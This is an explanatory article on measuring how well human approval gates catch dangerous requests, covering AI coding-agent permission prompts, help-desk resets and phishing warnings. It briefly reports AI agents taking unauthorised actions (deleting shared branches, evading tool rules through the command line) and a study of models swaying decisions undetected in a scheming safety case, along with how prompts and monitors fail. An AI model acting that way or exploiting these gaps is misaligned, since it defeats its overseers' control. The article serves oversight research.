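# Testing oversight systems that depend on a human decision

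## What a human gate is and how it fails

A human gate is a point in a process where a person decides whether an action goes ahead. This person, the approver, can allow a request, refuse it, or escalate it to someone better placed to decide. Most requests are harmless, and the gate exists for the few dangerous ones, which the approver should refuse or escalate. Computer security has relied on such gates for decades, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A gate may exist on paper yet stop very little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

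One such gate stands between a programmer's computer and an AI coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools that edit files and run commands. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user by default to approve each command or file change, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand, and according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software returns to manual approval once the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

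Help desks are an older case. When an employee who cannot log in phones for a new password, the worker who answers must decide whether the caller really is that employee. In July 2025 the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack that Clorox says cost it $380 million. According to the lawsuit, as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, a caller asked for a password reset and, when the worker told them to connect to the company network first, said they had no password for that either. In one transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the worker replies, "let me provide the password to you". The worker allegedly reset both passwords, then the caller's multi-factor authentication (the second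 proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and later changed the phone number that received the codes. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

The remaining human gate is the decision whether to trust an email, which almost everyone with an inbox has to make. A phishing email is a fraudulent message that imitates a trustworthy sender, and a reader who clicks its link or pays its invoice has approved the request, even without an explicit approval step. People find these decisions hard. In *Email fraud*, a study of how people respond to genuine and fraudulent messages, participants averaged 68% correct and nobody got every message right.

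### How a dangerous request gets through

In her 2008 paper *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a way to find where such decisions go wrong. She starts from research on warning labels, which treats a warning as a message that a person has to receive, process and act on. She adds what can get in the way: distractions, attackers who tamper with the message, and the person's own knowledge, motives and abilities. She means the framework as a checklist, not a precise model of the mind, and notes that people skip some steps and repeat others. For an approver, there are five steps: the request appears, and the approver notices it, understands it, judges it and acts.

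*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be followed through all five. An agent is about to run "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program. The program depends on a third-party package that contains a malicious script. During the build, the script will read the user's SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines, and change the user's command-line settings.

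The trouble starts with the display, which shows only the words "cargo build" and nothing about keys or settings, so even the most attentive expert could approve the command. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found uninformative approval prompts among the causes in 31 of them. People post reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common bad prompts are. Better wording of each prompt would not prevent every case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes harm that arises only from a combination of actions. An agent may have good reason to open a customer file and good reason to send an email, but an approver who sees the two requests separately can't see that together they would leak customer data.

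Zhong and colleagues built a file system that improves the display in the example by halting the script when it tries to access the key and showing the user which file it is trying to open. The user still has to notice the prompt. People pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly, and laboratory studies have measured this decline, called habituation, directly. Users may also overlook a prompt because it resembles something trivial. Cranor cites a study in which some users of Internet Explorer mistook its phishing warning for an ordinary "page not found" message. In another study she cites, a quarter of participants said they had not noticed warning symbols in a browser toolbar, even though the researchers had told them to look.

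Someone who reads the prompt carefully may not know what an SSH key is, or may know but have no idea what to do next. Cranor distinguishes understanding a hazard from knowing how to avoid it. In her browser example, some users who had never heard of phishing assumed that the email was genuine and that the warning meant a temporary fault at the website, so they kept going back and clicking the link. They came to no harm because the browser kept blocking the page. A test that recorded only whether people reached the fraudulent site would have counted them as successes, even though they had misunderstood the warning.

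Judgement is where the most can go wrong. When an agent has proposed sensible commands all afternoon, its user has a reason to trust the next one and may start to overrely on the agent, treating the proposal itself as evidence of safety. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which an AI system's recommendation changes how much evidence a person considers sufficient and therefore the kind of errors they make. Developers can also rely on being able to step in later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. That may be sensible when the worst outcome is a bad edit, but it is a poor choice for the SSH key, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

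Unlike the other failures, deception involves an opponent who adapts to the approver. The attacker who wrote the malicious package hid the theft inside a build, and the Clorox caller told a story like those help desks hear every day. Attackers can also forge the signs that people use to judge. Cranor mentions a demonstration in which malicious web servers made browsers display the lock icon of a secure connection when there was none. An attacker can therefore manipulate the display as well as the approver's reasoning, and an approver who does well against accidents may do badly against an attacker.

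Time pressure can also make a human gate fail. Security prompts interrupt people's work, and Cranor expects people to ignore a prompt when the delay bothers them more than the risk. Employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, as Gaube and colleagues note. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, the level of oversight varied with time pressure, as well as with trust, risk and the importance of the task.

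An approver who decides to refuse needs the authority and the means to do so, and the refusal has to stop the agent, which it often doesn't. Zhong and colleagues attribute 77 of their reports to a loophole in which the agent's rules cover its built-in tools but not the command line, so an agent barred from opening a file with a built-in tool can open it from the command line. Users also bypass the gate. In 80 reports the user had switched approval prompts off, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

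The Clorox allegations belong partly here. The company's rules told help-desk workers to use a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the name of the caller's manager and an account username. On Clorox's account, the worker did neither. The caller's story mattered, but the worker skipped the identity check rather than misjudging the evidence. Training workers to spot impostors would do little to fix that fault, whereas software that refuses to reset a password until the check is complete might do a lot.

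### Counting the errors

Every request is either dangerous or harmless, and the approver either stops it or lets it through. That leaves four outcomes.

| | Dangerous request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Approver refuses or escalates** | Catch | False alarm |
| **Approver lets it through** | Miss | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the approver stops, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses or escalates. The base rate is the share of all requests reaching the gate that are dangerous.

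Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. An approver who accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches nothing. A careful approver who stops 8 of the 10 dangerous requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones, about 200, is right only 98% of the time, so anyone ranking the two by accuracy would pick the one who catches nothing. Careful approvers are also hard to keep because they hold up their colleagues' work, refusing about 25 harmless requests for every dangerous one they stop. The low base rate can also reduce the share of dangerous requests that approvers catch, since people who seldom see threats tend to miss more of them.

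A catch rate on its own is also ambiguous, because a person can raise it simply by refusing more requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates skill at telling cases apart from readiness to refuse. The version in *Beyond detection rate* places every case on a single scale of evidence, which here is how suspicious a request looks. Dangerous requests tend to look more suspicious than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and the approver refuses everything above some line. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, which reflects how well the approver can tell them apart. The criterion is the position of the line, which reflects how ready the approver is to refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, notes that a single accuracy score cannot show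 which of the two has changed.

If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) are

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower *c* means a greater readiness to refuse. The careful approver, with *H* at 80% and *F* at 2%, has a *d′* of 2.90 and a *c* of 0.61.

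Now suppose an alarming memo raises the catch rate to 95%. If the memo has only made the approver more suspicious, *d′* stays at 2.90, *c* falls to −0.20 and the false-alarm rate climbs to nearly 11%, so the approver refuses about 1,050 harmless requests instead of 200. A clearer display might also raise the catch rate to 95% but keep false alarms at 2%, which would raise *d′* to 3.70. A tester who counted only catches could not distinguish the two changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point that a test scoring only catches rewards suspicion. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, avoided this problem by mixing genuine and phishing emails in a 40-item task and recording people's mistakes on both.

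The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. This happens with the approver who accepts everything, whose catch rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. The common repair, which *Measuring the Human Contribution* also recommends, adds one half to the number of catches and of false alarms, and one to the totals of dangerous and harmless requests. With 10 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, the repair gives this approver a *d′* of about 2.2, which is a good score even though the approver may not have read any requests. The score comes entirely from the difference in size between the two totals, so reports of *d′* for a gate where danger is rare should include the raw counts.

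Each of these figures can describe the approver alone or the whole system, and testers need to specify which. A component test examines one part by itself. Anthropic ran one when it replaced the text of a single permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether paid testers approved it; nothing dangerous could run whatever they chose. In an end-to-end test, the dangerous request must pass every safeguard a real one would meet, such as command filters, the approver and any checks after approval. This is closer to how Gaube and colleagues judge effective oversight, which is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also argue for assessing the whole configured system, and caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The Clorox help desk shows how the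 two kinds of test can give different results. Its procedure backed up the identity check with an email to the employee and the employee's manager after every reset. A tester who examined the check and the email separately might have counted two layers of protection, but according to Clorox, the worker who skipped the check did not send the emails either.

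## Stating what the gate must catch, and reading the records already held

If a company tells its auditors that "a human reviews every risky action," the claim is true even if the reviewer approves everything, so no measurement of the reviewer's performance could disprove it. To make the claim testable, the company has to specify which dangerous requests the reviewer will stop, who the reviewer is, how heavy the workload is, and what catch rate and false-alarm rate would count as failure.

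In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. DeepMind reasoned in part that ordinary human oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need their stealth, and its test results suggested that Gemini fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that DeepMind asserted the premise about oversight without demonstrating it. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human staff. They also found that the safety case did not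 specify who would review the model's work, who had authority to approve it, or how quickly anyone could intervene.

The reviewers gave counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. In 2012 a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million, without anyone needing stealth to cause it. One such case refutes the premise but doesn't show how often oversight fails. If DeepMind had claimed a rate instead, Knight Capital would not have refuted it, and someone could have measured it. Barrett and colleagues note that in one of DeepMind's own experiments, models had already swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to justify a release or had published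 it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a release would demand.

### Writing a claim that can fail

A testable claim about a coding agent might read as follows:

> When developers on the payments team review the agent's commands by hand in sessions of up to 100 prompts, they refuse or escalate at least 80% of commands that would send a password or key outside the company without the user's authorisation, and no more than 2% of harmless commands.

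The danger is usually the hardest part to define. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The deletion would have been harmless if the user had asked for it, so the claim above mentions authorisation as well as the command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check had identified the risky action but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Testers who write dangerous requests should therefore decide in advance what the user has authorised, and drop any request that two knowledgeable people would label differently.

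It also helps to set a separate minimum catch rate for each class of action that matters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard each is to undo, from reading data through moving funds to creating further agents. An approver who stops every suspicious payment may still approve suspicious changes to access rights, and a single catch rate for all twelve classes would hide that.

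The claim names a team because approvers differ. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. These figures describe autonomy rather than catch rates, but they are a reason not to assume that one group's result holds for another. The claim should also state whether the 80% is the team's average or a minimum for each member. Workload matters too, because Anthropic found in an experiment with 1,053 testers that people stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. A catch rate from the first ten prompts therefore can't support a claim about the hundredth.

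The required catch rate and false-alarm rate should come from what the organisation can tolerate. Suppose the team handles 200,000 requests a year and 20 of them are dangerous. With a catch rate of 80%, four get through, and with a false-alarm rate of 2%, developers refuse about 4,000 harmless requests. If four leaked keys a year is too many, the team needs a higher catch rate or another safeguard behind the approver. The 20 will usually be a guess, so it is worth repeating the calculation with 5 and with 100.

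A stricter claim also takes more requests to test. If the true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* independent test requests is *pⁿ*. To support a claim of "at least 80%" at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs *n* large enough that an approver who catches exactly 80% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. That takes 14 requests with no misses, or 22 if the tester allows one miss. With no misses allowed, a claim of 95% takes 59 requests and a claim of 99% takes 299. But 14 requests to one developer are not independent evidence about a team, because a careful person may catch them all while a colleague catches none.

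Finally, the claim needs an end date. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers list the changes that would invalidate a safety case and the evidence that would overturn it. For a human gate, those changes should include a new prompt display, a new agent, a jump in the number of prompts and staff turnover. In a worked example by Hsu and colleagues, a claim about a coding agent lasts one month, or until someone materially changes the model, its tools or the controls around it.

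### When reflexive approval disproves the claim

Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft from September 2026, propose that banks publish a profile for each AI agent they use, built around a claim that someone could prove false. The claim includes a level of autonomy from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The approver's behaviour separates the two levels. If the approval log shows people accepting requests by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even if its settings require approval for every step, and a bank's claim of T2 would be false.

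This improves on "a human reviews it" because the bank can fail the test. The draft lists the evidence to examine: how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject the agent's proposals, whether the prompt displays the resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also suggests inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice them. But it sets no thresholds for these measures, and it lists as an open question which log patterns show that someone reviewed a decision carefully.

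The bigger difficulty is that these indicators measure effort. Signs of reflexive approval can disprove a claim of careful oversight, but their absence doesn't show that the oversight works. An approver can take twenty seconds over each request, edit some, reject a few for being clumsy, and still miss every theft of a key. Approvers who know that their employer is timing them can also wait before clicking. The draft's example of a coding agent requires human approval before any code is merged, but its minimum standards all concern the agent's behaviour, and none sets a catch rate for the approver.

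### What Article 14 requires, and when

European law will soon give many organisations a reason to make such claims. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

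As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change. The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

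The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on loans and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses. It does not list software development, so the permission prompts of an ordinary coding agent probably fall outside Article 14, as do help-desk calls that involve no AI.

Even where it applies, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Its most specific requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article doesn't say how often they must be right. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying this part of the Act, and these could still give "effectively" a measurable meaning. Until then, a provider that wants to show effective oversight will have to choose its own measure, and a claim of the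 kind above would be a reasonable choice.

### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

The easiest evidence to get about a gate is the log of past decisions, if one exists. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of the developers surveyed reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. Anthropic, which sees usage data from Claude Code, reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company infers that many users approve them by reflex.

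They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. Take 10,000 requests of which 10 are dangerous, and an approver who rejects 3%, or 300. A perfect approver would have stopped the 10 dangerous requests and 290 harmless ones. A useless approver would have stopped 300 harmless ones. Their approval rates are identical. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of requests rejected is

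$$R = bH + (1-b)F$$

A log gives *R* but not the three quantities on the other side of the equation. More data makes *R* more precise, but separating the three quantities requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

The equation does limit *H* to at most *R*/*b*, because approvers can't catch more dangerous requests than they reject. This limit is useless when dangerous requests are rarer than rejections, because it is then above 100%. But suppose a security team later examines one kind of request and finds that 10% were dangerous, while approvers had rejected only 3%. The catch rate for those requests was then at most 30%, even if every rejection was correct.

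Browser warnings are an older example of why estimating a miss rate requires cases known to be dangerous. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. The browsers showed these warnings for sites on a list of dangerous ones, which had few errors, so the figures are fairly close to miss rates. Users also continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate and a third of Firefox's. These figures are not miss rates, because many certificate warnings came from harmless sites that were badly configured, and users were often right to continue. The gap between the browsers suggests that a warning's design affects what people do. Both browsers have since changed their warnings,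 so the percentages are out of date.

Rejections are as ambiguous as approvals. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and treats the difference as a sign that plans get more scrutiny. The rejections do show that users don't accept everything they are shown. But someone reading a plan is mostly deciding whether it is the work they wanted. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many rejected plans may therefore have been safe. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, draws a related distinction between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which a simple count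 of rejections would miss.

Decision times are slightly more informative, mainly when they are short. Most people read about four words a second, so someone who approves an unfamiliar forty-word request after one second can't have read all of it. A long delay shows much less, because the approver may have been doing something else. Edits are better evidence of attention, since an approver who corrects a file path has at least read the path. But that edit counts as a catch only if the original path was dangerous.

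### Actions that never reached the approver

An approval rate also covers only the prompts that people saw. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, so people catch no dangerous requests at the permission prompt in those sessions. If approvers caught 80% of dangerous requests in the other sessions, and such requests were equally common in both groups, the catch rate across all sessions would be 60%.

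Many more actions skip the prompt inside sessions that look supervised. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Such rules can be narrow, but 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A permissive rule may be a considered choice in a disposable test environment, or it may come from exhaustion. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

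These habits make the approval rate hard to follow over time. Anthropic reported 93% in an earlier account of Claude Code, so the rate seems to have risen. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started proposing better commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed as users wrote more rules. Anyone comparing two periods should count the actions that bypassed the approver in each and compare the same kinds of request.

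### Counting the harm that got through

Records of harm are a better guide to the miss rate than approvals are, because they start from something that went wrong. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode, where an automated check decides. Serious meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, and Anthropic's example of that level is deleting rows from a production database. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level tested.

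The comparison's great strength is that it uses real work, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, each mode might have had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, and the real ones could just as well show a wider gap than the percentages do. Finding out would require the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the systems flagged.

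There are other reasons for caution. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and people who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits from those who approved by hand. The grading model could also have made mistakes, which Anthropic could check by having people grade a sample.

Some of the 6.3% may be harm that no approver had a chance to stop. In manual mode, permissive rules broad enough to run arbitrary code still apply, so a harmful Python command might run without any prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside so that its check covers such commands. The lack of a prompt hardly matters when choosing between the two modes, since the harm is real either way, but it matters a great deal when estimating how well people judge prompts. Even a perfect count of harm would give only the misses, and calculating a catch rate also requires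 the number of dangerous requests that approvers stopped.

Collecting both is hard. When Anthropic tested its automated check on real dangerous actions, it had only 52 examples, compared with 10,000 samples of ordinary traffic. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Such a set is reasonable for testing software, but it would be a poor basis for grading the employees, because it leaves out any dangerous action that they approved and nobody noticed. Suppose approvers face 100 dangerous requests and stop 20, and later investigations uncover 20 of the 80 misses. The catch rate calculated from the 40 known cases is 50%, when the true rate is 20%, and it would be even higher if the investigations had found fewer misses.

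### What developers report about themselves

Surveys can measure whether people think they are paying attention, which logs don't record. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% said that they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people seem to be somewhat more careful where the stakes are obvious. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

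Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of the 201 who answered a question about security or privacy incidents and concerning practices involving agents, 147 knew of at least one. Of those 147, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for where they had been recruited, the odds of often approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of an incident (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adjusting for use matters because heavy users would be expected both to hear of more incidents and to approve more requests.

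The result does not establish that learning about incidents makes people careless, because careless approval could cause the incidents that people then know about, and developers who think about security may be more honest about their own habits. The sample was also far from random. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a warning email will fix a gate, or that Article 14's call for awareness of automation bias will change behaviour by itself.

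Self-reports are also limited because people don't always know how they review. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers intended to do and what they did. "Without close review" also describes effort, and a developer who glances at a familiar command and approves it may be making a good decision. Surveys are most useful for choosing what to test. In this survey, developers working on safety-critical systems reported more frequent approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action, so those systems would be a sensible place to start testing.

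### When the records justify a test

Some patterns in the records are suspicious enough to act on, even though they don't give a catch rate. Each also has a harmless explanation, and a good test would give different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Pattern in the records | Harmless explanation | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| People approve long requests faster than they could read them | They recognise familiar commands | Plant a dangerous command that closely resembles a familiar one |
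| Requests for secrets get the same decision times and rejection rates as routine edits | The requests for secrets were all legitimate | Plant requests for secrets that the task does not need |
| Rejections become rarer as a session goes on | The agent has learned what the user wants | Plant equally dangerous requests early and late |
| One approver rejects far fewer requests than colleagues do | That person's agent gets clearer instructions | Give several approvers the same mixture of requests |

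The comparison between secrets and routine edits is the most informative of these, because it uses what the organisation already knows about risk. An approver who treats both kinds of request alike is probably not weighing the danger. The comparison is also easy to make, because the log needs only the text the approver saw, when it appeared, the decision and when it was made. Logs should record the displayed text as well as the underlying command, because in a case like the malicious "cargo build" the person never saw the dangerous part.

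Other findings call for a repair before a test, such as a quarter of sessions skipping the prompt, a broad rule that lets any Python script run, or a prompt that doesn't name the affected file. Measuring how carefully people read the prompts can wait until these faults are fixed. A single confirmed case in which an approver read a clear request and allowed a disaster justifies testing, however good the rest of the log looks, because it proves that the miss rate is above zero but doesn't show how high it is.

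## Laboratory studies of warnings and prompts

In a laboratory study, researchers create the danger themselves, so they know which requests a careful person should have refused. An approval log doesn't contain that information. Usable security researchers, who study how people cope with security technology, have run such experiments since the late 1990s, mostly on browser warnings. A warning appears while a participant is doing something ordinary, such as shopping or checking a bank balance, and the researchers record whether the participant continues. The share of participants who stop is the warning's catch rate.

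But people in a laboratory know they are in a study. They may trust the university to keep them safe, hurry to finish, or suspect a trick, and each of these changes the catch rate. A few experiments give some idea of how large these effects are.

### Real accounts and borrowed ones

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up small facts on its website, such as the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor catching up on banking errands on a Sunday afternoon and logged in with details the researchers had made up. Twenty of the role-players also read that the doctor wanted to protect the password.

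The last three tasks showed increasingly obvious signs of attack. First, software on the laptop hid the browser's lock icon and the "https" in the address. Next, it put a misspelt maintenance notice in place of the picture each customer had chosen as proof that the site was genuine. Finally, it replaced the password page with a full-page warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, that recommended closing the site. The real connection to the bank stayed secure throughout.

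Everyone whose response the researchers could confirm entered a password after the first sign. All but two did so after the second, even though the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their picture. The groups behaved differently only at the warning page.

| Group | Withheld the password | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Role-play | 8 of 18 | 44% |
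| Role-play with a mention of security | 5 of 17 | 29% |

In total, 13 of the 35 role-players (37%) stopped, compared with 64% of the people who thought their own money was at risk. A tester who relied on role-play alone would have underestimated how often the warning stopped people who thought the risk was real.

The direction is plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 50 percentage points. Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many signs they ignored, and found a significant difference between the own-account group and all the role-players (p = 0.037). The difference was no longer significant when they left out the role-players who had read about security (p = 0.18). To detect a gap between 44% and 64% with 80% probability, a tester would need about 100 people in each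 group. The 64% also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude three people in the own-account group, who said they had entered their passwords at the warning page although the software had recorded nothing. Counting all three as catches gives 68%, and counting them as misses gives 56%.

The mention of security did not help, and the group that read it did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the hint was too subtle, or that the longer story made the risk feel more fictional. Blunter instructions probably have more effect. Schechter and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen, in which many participants shopping with invented card details did not check whether a page was secure until the researchers told them to behave securely. Some said they took no care because the data wasn't theirs.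 But in another study they describe, Wu and colleagues taught people to use an anti-phishing toolbar and asked them to protect a fictional employer's passwords, and fake websites still fooled them 34% of the time.

Patrick criticized the paper before it was presented. *Commentary on new usable security research* argued that Schechter and colleagues had misunderstood the psychology of taking part in research, and had therefore overestimated how often people ignore these signs in real life. Schechter and colleagues concede part of this. Their participants sat in a university building, had read that nobody would record sensitive information, and may have felt obliged to earn their $25. Three people had refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, so some of the most careful customers never took part. But other features of the study encouraged caution. Participants knew that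 someone was observing them, had already seen two odd things by the time the warning appeared, and had no urgent bill to pay.

Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these influences, so the 64% is a poor estimate of what the bank's customers would do at home. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because everyone sat in the same classrooms and saw the same pages. Schechter and colleagues accept role-play for comparing groups that get the same story but different security mechanisms.

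### Warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) made that kind of comparison in *You've Been Warned*, with participants using their own email accounts and credit cards. They recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they called an online shopping study. Each participant bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from eBay. After each purchase, while the participant filled in a questionnaire about shopping, the experimenter sent a phishing email about the order. The experimenter then asked the participant to check that the order was ready to ship.

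Of the 60 participants, 58 clicked a link in at least one of the fake emails. Their browsers then showed one of three warnings, or none. The Firefox warning and the "active" Internet Explorer warning blocked the page until the user chose what to do. The "passive" Internet Explorer warning was a small box that the user could only dismiss.

| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a phishing site |
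|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing by then, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason. A log would have shown only that the warning appeared and the user dismissed it.

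Firefox's perfect score of 20 catches out of 20 is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 14%. Egelman and colleagues also did not assign browsers at random, since participants used the one they already had. Half of the people who got the active Internet Explorer warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer showed a very similar page when a website's security certificate had expired, which is often harmless, so its users may have learned to click through. Familiarity might explain as much of the difference between the two browsers as the layout does.

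Across all the warnings, people who recognised one were less likely to read it fully (correlation −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." The pattern fits habituation, but a correlation can't prove it, because people who take risks online will also have seen more warnings.

Egelman and colleagues timed the phishing emails to arrive just after a purchase because participants had to click the link to see the warning. At least four participants said this timing contributed to their ignoring the warning. The miss rates therefore apply to a well-timed attack, and would probably be lower for a generic phishing email.

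Exit interviews showed that about a third of those who heeded a warning and left the site thought their orders would now be cancelled, because they still believed the emails came from Amazon or eBay. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, then went back to the email and clicked again four or five times before deciding that the website was broken. Cranor, a co-author, uses cases like these in her framework. All of these people count as catches, but the ones who trusted the email might well have given the same attacker their details over the phone. Asking participants why they stopped takes a few minutes and distinguishes those who stopped because they distrusted the email from those who stopped for other reasons.

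### How far people trust the laboratory

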